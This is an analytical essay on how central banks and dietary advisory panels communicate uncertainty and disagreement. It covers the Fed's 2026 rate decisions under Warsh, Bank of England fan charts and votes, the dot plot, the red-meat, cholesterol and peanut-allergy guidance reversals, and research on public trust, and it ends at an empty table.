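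A review every five years could easily lead the Federal Reserve to keep preparing for the last crisis. The 2020 statement drew on a decade of low inflation, and high inflation arrived within months. The 2025 statement is less open to this criticism. It removed commitments that suited only one kind of shock, much as Levin and Williams would advise, and kept the lesson of the 2010s that unemployment can fall below estimates of the NAIRU without harm. A committee preoccupied with 2022 might instead have promised to raise its rate whenever employment looked too high. The staff were similarly careful about forecasting, finding that vacancies per unemployed worker would have helped to predict the pandemic inflation but warning that the measure might be less useful in normal times.

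The review, though, came far too late to correct the error. Officials abandoned the word "transitory" in November 2021 and the near-zero rate four months later, but the statement behind the mistake stayed in force until August 2025. Members had already corrected course at ordinary meetings by looking at new data and changing their votes.

### The energy shock of 2026

Inflation was already above target when the war with Iran pushed up energy prices in 2026. In July the FOMC decided to wait, even though its members agreed that inflation was too high. Warsh said in his Jackson Hole speech that most members had wanted more information on supply chains, investment and geopolitics first. He put inflation at 3.7% over twelve months and 4.1% over six (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he's thinking*). He said the central bank was responsible for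 "65 months of sustained, elevated inflation".

Warsh's speech departed clearly from the Fed's 2021 position. He called 2% a "firm, fixed target" and said that inflation does not necessarily return to its average by itself. According to *Fed's Warsh* (Schulze, 2026), he said the committee should leave the policy rate alone only if it was confident that underlying inflation was moving to the target "clearly and at sufficient speed". In 2021, by contrast, the Fed had wanted evidence that inflation would last before it acted.

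On 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%. The economy was very different from how it had been in March 2022.

| | Before the March 2022 rise | Before the September 2026 rise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | 0 to 0.25% | 3.5 to 3.75% |
| PCE inflation over a year | Over 6% | 3.8% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Yearly rise in private employers' labour costs | 4.4% | 3.3% |

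The policy rate was about 6 percentage points below inflation in early 2022, but roughly equal to it in September 2026. Labour costs were rising more slowly than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve minutes, and long-term inflation expectations were stable. In Bernanke and Blanchard's model, the effect of a jump in energy prices on inflation fades fairly quickly under these conditions because wages do not prolong it.

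Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) reports that the median committee member expected inflation of 3.7% in 2026 and 2.3% in 2027. This looks uncomfortably like the June 2021 forecast of 3.4% followed by 2.1%. The calmer labour market makes the forecast more believable this time. But the pandemic, tariffs, war and the AI building boom have each given officials a new reason to expect a temporary rise. A central bank can be right to ignore each shock on its own and still miss its target for years if the shocks keep coming.

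Critics questioned whether the Fed's September rate rise followed a consistent strategy. Brooks (2026), in *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh*, argued that one-off price increases had distorted the latest figures and that underlying inflation was slowing fast. He found little in the data to explain why Warsh had moved from patience in July to raising rates in September. He concluded that the Fed had reacted to a jump in long-term bond yields, and called its approach a "narrative" rather than a framework.

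His account of yields is plausible, since a jump can mean investors doubt the Fed's resolve. But the economic data had changed too. By the September meeting, unemployment had fallen, hiring had picked up, and the staff put core inflation, which leaves out energy and many foods, at 3.4%, no lower than the month before. Brooks's argument for discounting the price figures also resembled the one officials had made in 2021. He may be right this time, but after 65 months the Fed had good reason to ask for more evidence.

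The committee soon stopped applying Warsh's test strictly. In October it left the rate unchanged, over two dissents, although Warsh said inflation was too high and energy prices had risen again. Scripps News' *Fed poised to raise interest rates despite Trump's demands for cuts* (2026) reported on 8 December that the Fed was preparing another increase as inflation worsened. If inflation spreads from energy to wages in 2027, the October pause will look like a smaller version of the 2021 mistake. The rise Hammack and Cook wanted will have been unnecessary, at least for this shock, if the shock fades.

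### Another review, four years early

The Fed was not due to review its strategy again until around 2030, but Warsh acted sooner. At his Senate hearing in April 2026, he said a new inflation framework was needed because of errors made during the pandemic, according to GMT8 Press' *Warsh* (2026). In June he set up five task forces. The Federal Reserve's *Inflation Frameworks* (2026) describes the one that will re-examine what drives inflation and how the Fed responds. Its leaders are the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw; Thomas Sargent, whose work on robust control and the 1970s appears above; and William White, a former adviser at the Bank for International Settlements.

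A new chairman has reopened a strategy that the FOMC had approved unanimously less than a year earlier, much as new secretaries reopened the Dietary Guidelines. The process so far looks less partisan. Rugaber (2026), in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*, notes that most task force leaders are prominent economists and business figures, not longtime critics of the Fed. They will report to the FOMC, where Warsh has one of twelve votes. He has said that their recommendations will not affect current decisions, so the committee must handle the energy shock under the 2025 strategy.

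Warsh says little about where rates are heading. Adam Posen, the president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, says in Semafor's *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics* that this makes it "very hard to see if you're learning". Officials' forecasts in 2021 were badly wrong, but because they were published, anyone could see when the errors began and how slowly the committee responded.

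Warsh will also have the FOMC discuss strategy more often than every five years. One of its eight meetings in 2027 and two in 2028 will deal only with strategy, and no vote on the interest rate is expected at them. Members could then question an assumption, such as that inflation is transitory, within a year of adopting it. But in 2028 they would have only six scheduled meetings at which to change the rate, and the Fed's main problem in 2021 was that it acted too late.

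## Publishing uncertainty and disagreement

The Fed's 2021 publications exposed its mistake about inflation but, in Warsh's view, may also have slowed its response. Central banks and dietary panels have tried several ways to tell the public how unsure they are and who disagrees, but readers have misunderstood all of them to some degree.

### Fan charts

Before February 1996, the Bank of England drew its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded area around it. The area extended above and below the line by the average size of past forecast errors, so inflation should have fallen inside it slightly more than half the time. But many readers thought its edges marked the highest and lowest inflation the Bank considered possible.

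*The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998) explains that in the Bank of England's fan chart, inflation at any given date has a 10% chance of falling in the darkest band, which contains the single most likely path. Eight pairs of lighter bands bring the total to 90%, leaving a 10% chance that inflation falls outside the fan.

The bands come from a bell curve with one side stretched, called a two-piece normal distribution. Let *m* be the most likely rate of inflation (the mode), *d* the standard deviation below it and *u* the standard deviation above it. Then

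chance that inflation exceeds *m* = *u* / (*d* + *u*)

average inflation = *m* + 0.8 × (*u* − *d*).

If *m* is 2%, *d* is 1 and *u* is 2, inflation has a two-in-three chance of exceeding 2%, and its average is 2.8%. The whole fan runs from about 0.4% to 5.3%.

The staff based the width on the Bank's past forecast errors, and the MPC could then change it. In February 2003, members temporarily widened the fans because of the threat of war in Iraq. They adjusted the skew more often. In 1997, several British building societies (mortgage lenders owned by their customers) became banks and gave those customers a windfall. The Bank thought people would probably spend little of it in the first year, but saw more risk of higher spending than of lower. Suppose higher spending had a 30% chance of happening and would have added a percentage point to inflation. The staff would then stretch the upper side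 of the curve until average inflation was 0.3 points above the mode.

The darkest band of the fan chart, which contains the mode, can be a poor summary of the forecast. Wallis (1999) pointed out in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* that the mode understates average inflation when the risks are mostly upward. The mode is the best forecast only if a small miss is as bad as a huge one. In November 2022 the MPC raised its rate by 0.75 points, partly because of the upward risk, even though the Bank's central projection had inflation falling to 1.4% in two years and to zero in three. Deputy governor Dave Ramsden spoke of a "historically large skew", according to Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*, but someone who looked only at the darkest band would have missed it.

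The early fans for inflation were probably too wide. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, found that inflation two years ahead landed in the central half of the fan 18 times out of 22, when 11 would be expected. For economic growth over the next few months, the fans were too narrow, mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures. The sample was small, and forecasts made three months apart cover mostly the same period, so a run of luck could explain much of the inflation result.

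By 2005 the Bank had cut the width of its inflation fan almost in half, as stable years replaced volatile ones in its record of errors. Elder and colleagues did not think the Bank should have narrowed it faster, because nobody could explain why the economy had become so stable or be sure that it would last. They were right to be careful, because the Bank's typical error one year ahead was seven times as large after mid-2021 as in 2015–19, and a fan based only on the calmer period would have implied that such errors were practically impossible. The actual fans were wider because they drew on errors since 2004, but any width based on past errors will be too small when a shock is bigger than those in the record.

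Bernanke watched the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee prepare its fan charts in 2023 and recommended ending them. Members' adjustments to the width and skew had little or no basis in data, so the charts gave a false sense of precision. The charts for inflation, growth and unemployment should also be consistent with one another, since a rise in energy prices that raises inflation will usually lower output, but making them consistent would take hundreds of simulations. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed thought the charts communicated little. He suggested that the Bank publish its record of past forecast errors, describe the risks in words and add alternative scenarios.

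Some of the British economists whose responses Aikman and Barwell collected wanted to keep the fan charts. Michael Grady called their removal "a retrograde step". Aikman noted that outsiders could check a fan chart against outcomes over the years, and he saw no comparable test for scenarios. Bernanke's criticism is convincing about the skew, which was mostly guesswork. It is less convincing about the width, which started from a simple record that anyone could verify. Bernanke also wanted the Bank to keep publishing the width in another form.

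Fan charts face a harder problem when experts hold conflicting models, which *Recognizing and Communicating Uncertainty in Monetary Policy Projections* gives as one reason why believable charts are difficult to build. If one model predicts inflation of 2% and another 6%, a single-humped curve centred on 4% makes 4% look the most likely outcome, though neither model predicts it. Britton and colleagues had foreseen this and wrote that the Bank could draw a curve with two humps if two distinct outcomes were about equally likely.

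### Scenarios

A central bank can present competing accounts of the economy separately by publishing scenarios, which are forecasts rerun with one or more assumptions changed. Since November 2025 the Bank of England's quarterly report has included a section on risks and scenarios, as described in the Bank's *An overview of upcoming changes to the Bank’s monetary policy communications*.

The first edition had one scenario in which inflation persisted and another in which demand weakened, and the staff ran several policy rules in each. Readers could see which two risks the MPC was weighing and roughly how a central bank might respond to them, which a skewed fan chart cannot show. But scenarios don't come with probabilities, and two on opposite sides of a forecast tend to look equally likely even if nobody thinks they are.

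Neither scenario resembled what happened. The war with Iran began less than four months later, and by November 2026 the MPC expected inflation to reach about 5%. Nobody could fairly have asked the Bank to predict the war, but scenarios cover only what the committee has imagined. A fan chart leaves some room for unforeseen shocks because its width reflects past surprises.

Scenarios and stated assumptions are more useful once a shock has arrived. The MPC said in July 2026 that its view of the energy shock depended on the economy being weak, so readers could see why stronger data changed its mind by November. The November report also lists what will determine how quickly inflation falls, including how long energy prices keep rising, how wages respond and how strong demand remains. Outsiders can follow all three and form their own view of when the MPC should change policy.

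Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, objected that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". Kate Barker thought scenarios would be less good at showing uncertainty about how a known shock feeds through the economy. The MPC could partly answer these objections by giving each scenario a rough probability, but its members would then have to agree on numbers much like those behind the skew, which Bernanke found had little support.

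### The dot plot

The Fed publishes uncertainty about its own decisions. Since 2012, it has released a chart four times a year on which each dot is one official's view of the right policy rate at the end of a given year. All nineteen governors and regional presidents can take part, including the seven presidents who have no vote that year. The dots are anonymous, so nobody can tell which belong to voters.

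A dot shows what an official thinks the committee should do, which, as Bernanke explains, may differ from what the official expects it to do. A president who expects to lose the argument for a rate rise will still submit a high dot. The chart also doesn't link the dots to forecasts, so a high dot may come from someone who expects more inflation or is less willing to tolerate it.

Newspapers and investors usually summarise the chart by its median. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* that in June 2026 one official favoured a lower rate by the end of the year, eight no change, three a single quarter-point rise and six more than one. The median of eighteen dots is the midpoint of the ninth and tenth, so it fell halfway between no change and one rise, which nobody had proposed. Warsh, the nineteenth official, had declined to submit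 a dot. His dot would have moved the median to no change if he had chosen no change, or to one rise if he had chosen a rise.

The median is easily misread as a promise, partly because the Fed publishes it as a single number with no margin of error. In March 2021 the median dot showed a rate near zero until the end of 2023, but by then the rate was over 5.25%. Although Powell told reporters in June 2021 to take the dots with "a big grain of salt", the Fed's formal guidance at the time was consistent with them, which made his warning less persuasive. Officials also change their minds between charts. Warsh said his colleagues had submitted their June dots in pencil, with "big erasers".

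The median is still somewhat useful as a forecast if it is close to what most of the committee wants. Jumana Saleheen of the investment firm Vanguard argued in Aikman and Barwell's collection that MPC members should publish their own forecasts for the policy rate, because each of them is individually accountable. Bernanke outlined a version in which each member would project the rate one and two years ahead, presumably under their own name. Readers could then compare a member's dots with that member's votes, which the Fed's chart doesn't allow.

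### Votes and the reasons for them

The Bank of England publishes the name and vote of every MPC member on the day of the decision. Since November 2025, each of the nine members has also had a paragraph in the minutes to explain their view. Chief economist Huw Pill had announced the change the month before, Schomberg reported for Reuters. The paragraphs give members a regular place to disagree with the Bank's forecast as well as its decision. A 2012 review proposed that the MPC vote on the forecast too, but the Bank did not adopt the idea.

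The paragraphs were useful straight away. In November 2025 the MPC voted five to four to keep its rate at 4%, with the minority wanting a cut. The governor, Andrew Bailey, voted with the majority but wrote that he expected further cuts if inflation kept falling and wanted to see more evidence first. In December he switched sides, and the committee voted five to four to cut the rate. The November vote count alone would have shown that the committee was close to a cut, but not who was likely to switch or why.

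*Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (Petra Gerlach-Kristen, 2004) tests whether votes predict later decisions. Gerlach-Kristen subtracted the rate the committee chose from the average rate its members had voted for. This difference helped to predict the next changes in the policy rate, even after she allowed for what market interest rates already implied. The table shows this difference for a few close or recent votes.

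| Meeting | Vote | Average vote minus the rate chosen | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, June 2007 | 5–4 to hold; four wanted a rise | +0.11 | Rise in July |
| MPC, November 2025 | 5–4 to hold; four wanted a cut | −0.11 | Cut in December |
| MPC, February 2026 | 5–4 to hold; four wanted a cut | −0.11 | No cut; a rise in November |
| FOMC, October 2026 | 10–2 to hold; two wanted a rise | +0.04 | Investors expected a rise in December |
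| MPC, November 2026 | 8–1 to raise; one wanted a bigger rise | +0.03 | Not yet known |

The February 2026 vote signalled the wrong direction because the war began later that month. A vote reflects how members read the evidence they have, so it gives no warning of a shock that none of them foresees.

Votes are also informative only if members vote independently. In *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012) simulated a committee and showed that its votes revealed little about future interest rates if members followed their chairman. They then found that real votes helped predict rates in Britain, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland.

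The FOMC has a stronger tradition of following the chair, especially among the governors. Its post-meeting statement names the dissenters and briefly says what they wanted. In October 2026, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack voted for a rate rise, the first time since October 1992 that a governor and a regional president had dissented on the same side (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). In April 2026, Stephen Miran had wanted a cut, while three presidents dissented over the Fed's guidance about later meetings, because the statement hinted that cuts were coming.

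Warsh had said he wanted a "good family fight", and by his second meeting, in July, he had faced more early dissents than any new chair since 1970 (Burns 2026, *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*). Public votes can also be uncomfortable for members, because politicians who want to replace them can see how they voted. President Trump has been trying to fire Cook, and Irwin notes that Trump has often accused governors appointed by his predecessor of blocking rate cuts for political reasons.

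### Whether an audience makes members conform

Even a published vote understates disagreement. Ellen Meade (2005), an economist who had worked at the Fed, read transcripts of FOMC meetings from 1989 to 1997. She found that members disagreed with the chairman's proposal in discussion about 30% of the time but voted against it only about 7.5% of the time. The ten members in the majority of the 10–2 vote in October 2026 may therefore not all have agreed.

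Transcripts reveal more of the disagreement, but members who expect publication may speak differently. Researchers could test this at the Fed by comparing what FOMC members said before and after they learned that transcripts of their meetings existed. Staff had long taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members thought the staff then erased everything. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Alan Greenspan disclosed that transcripts had survived, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

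Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that Federal Open Market Committee members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993. Their explanation is that a member who publicly disagrees with the chairman risks looking wrong later, while one who agrees with him would be wrong along with others.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) also found a benefit in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They used software to sort members' words into topics and compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newer members have more of a reputation to earn. After 1993, the newer members covered more topics and used more data when they discussed the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. But when they discussed the interest rate, they kept closer to the chairman's topics and debated less.

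The researchers then measured whose topics other members later took up. Newer members gained influence, so Hansen and his colleagues concluded that better preparation outweighed conformity. That conclusion is weaker than the first two findings, because a member can influence what colleagues discuss without improving the decision, and no one has shown that the change led the FOMC to set better interest rates. Greenspan's standing was also rising in those years, which could explain some of the drop in dissent, though it would not obviously make newer members prepare more.

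A committee can try to get better preparation without the conformity by publishing only part of its discussion. Warsh recommended this to the Bank of England in a 2014 review of its transparency. The MPC now publishes a transcript of the final meeting of each policy round after eight years, but does not transcribe its earlier discussions. Warsh also recommended releasing the minutes on the day of the decision, which most central banks still take weeks to do.

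### How dietary panels report doubt

Dietary panels tend to publish a grade for the evidence but not a vote. The systematic reviews behind the Dietary Guidelines rate the evidence for each conclusion as strong, moderate or limited, or leave it ungraded. The members of the Advisory Committee then sign a single report. The 2020 committee reported "moderate evidence" on alcohol and deaths, but not whether any member doubted its advice to lower the limit for men.

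Minority reports are rare. The three senators who objected to a specific cholesterol limit in 1977 published one, but they were politicians. The National Academies let committee members attach a dissent to a report, but few do. When the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified processed meat as a cause of cancer in 2015, it reported that a majority of its experts had found the evidence sufficient, without naming the others. The panel that Edward Ahrens chaired in 1979 was unusually open, publishing the spread of its members' scores as well as the average.

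The two bodies' tasks partly explain the difference. An MPC member has to vote for a number on a fixed day, so disagreement is hard to hide. A dietary panel has two years to find wording that everyone can accept, and the word "limit" is easier to agree on than a figure. But a consensus report makes it hard for a health official to tell whether the scientists agree or have just stopped arguing.

Some panels also grade the strength of their advice. Under GRADE, a widely used system, a strong recommendation is one that nearly all informed people would want to follow, while a weak or conditional recommendation is one that most would want to follow but many would not. In 2015, the World Health Organization strongly recommended keeping free sugars below 10% of calories and conditionally suggested going below 5%, so governments could clearly see which limit had better support.

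Readers can badly misunderstand a grade, as happened with the advice on red meat that the group NutriRECS published in October 2019. Bradley Johnston, then at Dalhousie University in Canada, led the group. Its 14-member panel suggested that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did, which it called a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. Three of the 14 voted instead for a weak recommendation to eat less, and the panel published that split.

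The panel had commissioned reviews of the evidence. The studies implied that if 1,000 people gave up three servings of meat a week, there would be about seven fewer deaths from cancer over a lifetime and about four fewer from heart disease over 11 years. Most of the studies followed people who chose their own diets, which GRADE normally rates as low-certainty evidence. Another review found that meat eaters enjoy meat and are reluctant to give it up. The panel decided that for most individuals the small, uncertain benefit did not justify giving up meat they enjoy. It did not consider the environment or animal welfare.

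The journal's press release, headed "No need to reduce red or processed meat consumption for good health", turned weak advice about an uncertain benefit into a confident statement that there was no benefit. Frank Hu and other Harvard researchers argued that the advice itself was wrong. They said that one of the panel's own reviews had linked diets with less meat to 13% lower mortality, and that GRADE suits drug trials better than nutrition, where long trials are rarely possible. The New York Times reported that Johnston had not disclosed that an industry-backed group paid for his earlier study of sugar guidelines. The study had appeared within the three years the journal asked about, but Johnston said the money had arrived before then.

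Much of the disagreement was about values and the burden of proof. Seven deaths per 1,000 people is a small risk for one person, but across 200 million adults it would be 1.4 million deaths. The panel was advising individuals, whereas Hu and his colleagues were thinking about the whole population, as Mark Hegsted had in 1977. The low grade didn't determine the advice, since three members accepted it and still wanted people to eat less meat. The panel had been open about all of this, but the default it chose, that people should carry on as they were, influenced the headlines more than the word "weak" did.

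### The case for saying less

Warsh has decided that the Fed publishes too much about its future decisions. He has long argued that forward guidance ties officials to a path for interest rates even when the data change. Besides withholding his dot in June 2026, he set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot, and said a new system might be in place by the end of the year. The Fed's statements are shorter now. Questions at his press conferences take about half an hour instead of 45 minutes, according to *美联储重磅改革落地* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

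Some of Warsh's critics accept his diagnosis. The economist Tim Mahedy, in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (Mahedy, 2026), agrees that published forecasts had started to corner officials and encourage groupthink, but he calls Warsh's handling of the change "a masterclass in poor management". The columnist Nicholas Spiro thinks forward guidance often backfired, but he argues in *Silence isn’t golden for a world looking to Kevin Warsh’s Fed* (Spiro, 2026) that informing markets about the policy outlook is still the central bank's job.

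Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, objects more strongly. In *Kevin Warsh's approach to Fed policy is deeply flawed* (Dudley, 2026), he accuses Warsh of wanting to outsource monetary policy to financial markets. One danger is circularity, because bond yields depend heavily on what investors expect the Fed to do. If the Fed takes its lead from bond yields, it and investors are copying each other's guesses, and a mistake can persist because each thinks the other has better information.

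Other Fed officials also keep giving investors guidance when the chairman is quiet. By early July they were giving speeches that leaned towards higher rates, according to Raw Story's *New Fed chair's silence is speaking louder than he realizes* (2026), but they could not speak for the committee.

The cut to seven rate votes in 2027 and six a year from 2028 makes this more important. Warsh is keeping the other meetings for strategy because, he says, a group with diverse views needs time to rethink the big questions. Officials seem largely to support the change, since more evenly spaced meetings would give them more data before each vote. But ten weeks will separate the November 2027 vote from the next one in January 2028. In *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, Gerlach (2026) expects a modest effect, with rate changes more likely and perhaps larger at each meeting. The law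 requires only four meetings a year, so he thinks Warsh could go further.

Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) summarises objections that former officials shared with the New York Times. William English, who used to run the Fed's monetary affairs division, said that a committee that meets very often can say less, because the public will soon learn its views from its next decision. "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter," he said. Donald Kohn thought clearer signals could let the Fed avoid unusually large moves or emergency meetings, because markets can't adjust in advance to worries that officials keep to themselves. Esther George, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, was less concerned about the meeting schedule than about how the committee makes and explains its decisions.

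English's argument is hard to answer, since Warsh is reducing both the number of decisions and the explanation between them. But Warsh's complaint about guidance is also fair, and the two views are compatible if the Fed distinguishes between promising a policy and explaining its reasons. A promise to keep the rate near zero until certain conditions are met can trap a committee, as it probably did in 2021, but officials can explain what they are watching and what would change their votes while remaining free to act. In November 2026 the MPC said that policy was "not on a pre-set path" and published nine members' reasons alongside its decision.

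## Public trust after official advice is reversed

Officials who act before the science is settled will sometimes have to reverse their advice. Researchers may publish new evidence, officials may admit that they misjudged the evidence they had, or a new government may disagree with the last one. People may forgive a change that follows new evidence more readily than one that follows an election. There is little direct evidence for this, because most surveys track trust in an institution while many other things are changing too.

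### The cholesterol limit

In 1977 three senators objected to setting a specific cholesterol limit for the general public. The American limit of 300 mg a day, less than the amount in two eggs, lasted until 2015. That year's Advisory Committee called cholesterol "not a nutrient of concern for overconsumption" because it had found no appreciable link between the cholesterol people eat and the cholesterol in their blood. The liver makes most of the body's cholesterol, and in many people it makes less when they eat more.

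The departments removed the 300 mg daily limit on cholesterol from the 2015–2020 Dietary Guidelines but still told people to eat as little cholesterol as they could within a healthy diet. The change made little practical difference because Americans already averaged about 270 mg a day, and most foods high in cholesterol, apart from eggs and shellfish, are also high in saturated fat, which the Guidelines still limited.

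It is hard to say whether new evidence or an old mistake prompted the change. The case for a specific limit had been weak from the start, but the departments did not call the limit an error. Later research has not settled the matter. In 2019 Victor Zhong and colleagues pooled six American studies with 29,615 adults and found that cardiovascular risk was 17% higher for each extra 300 mg of cholesterol a day. People in those studies chose their own diets, so the link may not be causal. Still, someone who heard in 2015 that eggs were fine could read in 2019 that they might not be.

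### Peanuts for infants

The reversal on peanuts has a much clearer cause. British guidelines in 1998 and American ones in 2000 advised against giving allergenic foods to infants at high risk of allergy, and against mothers eating these foods while pregnant or breastfeeding. According to *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware*, a review of the American advice, doctors feared that early contact might trigger an allergy and told parents to wait until the child was three. Avoiding peanuts seemed to carry no risk, much as eating less fat had seemed harmless to Mark Hegsted.

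Studies of peanut avoidance did not show a benefit, and the experts withdrew the advice in 2008. Researchers had also noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. Israeli parents usually introduced peanut at about seven months, while British parents waited until after the first birthday.

*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) tested whether eating peanut early explained the difference. The trial, known as LEAP, enrolled 640 British infants aged 4 to 10 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The researchers pricked each infant's skin with peanut extract, excluded those who reacted strongly, and randomly assigned the rest to avoid peanut until age five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, mostly as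 a puffed snack. At five, nearly all the children ate peanut under supervision to test for allergy.

| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoided peanut | Allergic at five, assigned to eat peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 children) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Small reaction (98 children) | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups together | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Giving peanut early prevented about one allergy for every seven high-risk infants, according to the combined figures in *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*. Parents in the LEAP trial knew which group their child was in, but the investigators used a blinded test with a placebo for any child who seemed likely to react. Only ten families dropped out. The trial also avoided the usual problems of diet trials, because the allergy appeared within five years and families largely kept to the plan.

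In 2017 an American expert panel based new advice on the LEAP trial in *Addendum Guidelines for the Prevention of Peanut Allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues). The panel recommended that infants with severe eczema or egg allergy start eating peanut at 4 to 6 months, usually after an allergy test. Those with milder eczema were to start at around 6 months, and other infants whenever it suited the family. The panel rated the evidence moderate for the high-risk infants and low for the others, whom LEAP had not studied. A second trial, in ordinary infants, had found no benefit when it compared the groups as assigned, probably because many families did not follow the feeding plan.

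Allergy diagnoses have since fallen. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues, 2025) compared records from American paediatric practices before the new advice and after the 2017 guidelines. Among children up to age three, diagnosed peanut allergy fell from 0.79% to 0.45%. Diagnoses of any food allergy fell from 1.46% to 0.93%, a drop of about one child in 190.

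The fall in peanut allergy after the 2017 advice comes from a before-and-after comparison, which cannot show that the advice caused it. Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) reports that diagnosed milk allergy fell by about the same proportion, from 0.38% to 0.21%, although the advice was about peanut. Doctors may have changed how they test for allergies, but a general change in testing would not easily explain why egg allergy fell only from 0.6% to 0.56%. Given the LEAP trial's results, early feeding probably accounts for part of the fall in peanut allergy, though the records cannot show how much.

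The fall also suggests that many parents accepted the opposite of what doctors had told earlier families, but it doesn't measure trust. In a 2018 survey by Ruchi Gupta and colleagues, 93% of American paediatricians knew of the new guidelines, but only 29% followed them fully. The obstacles they named included parents' fears of an allergic reaction and their own uncertainty about how to apply the advice.

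### What contradictory news does

Research on contradictory nutrition news comes closer to measuring the effect on trust. In *Adverse outcomes associated with media exposure to contradictory nutrition messages* (2013), communication researcher Rebekah Nagler used a national survey to ask people how much conflicting news they had come across on subjects such as wine, fish and coffee. According to InSight+ (2014), 72% of the 631 respondents reported medium or high exposure. Those with more exposure were more confused about what to eat. More confused people tended to show more "backlash", a negative view of nutrition advice and research, and people with more backlash were less inclined to follow even undisputed advice, such as eating fruit and vegetables.

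A survey like this cannot establish the order of events, since people who already distrust nutrition scientists may notice and remember contradictions more. *Confusion and nutritional backlash from news media exposure* addressed that problem by randomly assigning what 901 American adults read. Contradictory news about carbohydrates and fats increased both confusion and backlash, compared with reading nothing or reading established advice on subjects other than diet. It also caused more confusion than consistent nutrition news did. The articles caused these effects, but the experiment measured attitudes straight after reading, among people who take online surveys for pay.

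The source of the contradiction may matter too. Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson surveyed 676 people in Britain for *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* (2021). Conflicting information from television and online news was associated with more confusion, and conflicting information from health professionals with more backlash. Conflicting information from social media and health websites was associated with less backlash, which shows how hard such correlations are to interpret.

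None of these studies tested an official reversal. A reader who sees two experts disagree has no way to tell who is right, whereas an agency that changes its advice can explain why.

### Admitting doubt in advance

If people lose trust because they thought the old advice was certain, officials could limit the loss by stating their doubts early. This would help little if admitting doubt reduced trust as much as a later reversal would.

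Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, they presented facts such as the unemployment rate with or without a statement of uncertainty. The statement gave either a numerical range around the figure or said only that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both cases, but the range reduced their trust in the number and its source very little, if at all, while the vague wording reduced it more. This may be because a range suggests that somebody has measured the uncertainty, whereas the vague wording sounds evasive.

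Those experiments tested statistics that nobody later withdrew. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner came closer to testing a reversal in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), which reports five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the Covid pandemic. Playing down the uncertainty in projections could increase support at first, but a later reversal weakened that gain and could reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some cases. Charlotte Dries and colleagues found in *When evidence changes* (2024) that people who had heard about the uncertainty beforehand lost less trust when the evidence changed.

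Together, the experiments support publishing a range with the original advice. They are weaker evidence about the effects over years, when most people learn of a reversal from a headline or from a politician who wants to exploit it.

### Why central banks depend on trust

Parents' trust in the panel that recommended peanuts for infants affects whether they follow the advice, but not how peanuts affect an infant's immune system. In monetary policy, trust also changes how the policy works, because the inflation people expect influences the wages they ask for and the prices they set.

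Suppose a shock has pushed inflation to 6%. People who trust the central bank expect it to fall to 2% next year, and everyone else expects it to stay at 6%. Average expected inflation is then 2.8% if 80% of people trust the bank and 4.4% if only 40% do. If inflation follows expectations one for one, the bank must offset 0.8 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second to get back to 2%, so it has to slow the economy three times as much when trust is lower.

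The numbers are invented, but research on households fits the idea. In *Trust in the Central Bank and Inflation Expectations*, Dimitris Christelis and colleagues (2020) found that Dutch households that trusted the European Central Bank more expected lower inflation on average and were less uncertain about it, though trusting people may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. In an experiment with American households, Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber found that telling people the Fed's inflation target lowered their inflation forecasts, and that a newspaper article about an FOMC meeting had about half as much effect. The experiment shows that information from a central bank can change expectations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of trust.

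### British satisfaction through the inflation

Every quarter the Bank of England has a survey firm ask people how well it is "doing its job to set interest rates to control inflation". Net satisfaction is the percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied. It was +25 in February 2021, according to Bank of England (2021), and had fallen to +18 by August. FXStreet's *BoE Survey* (2023) reported a record low of −21 two years later. The table also draws on ShareCompare (2025) and Bank of England (2026).

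| Survey | Net satisfaction | Expected inflation, next year | Expected inflation, longer term |
|---|---|---|---|
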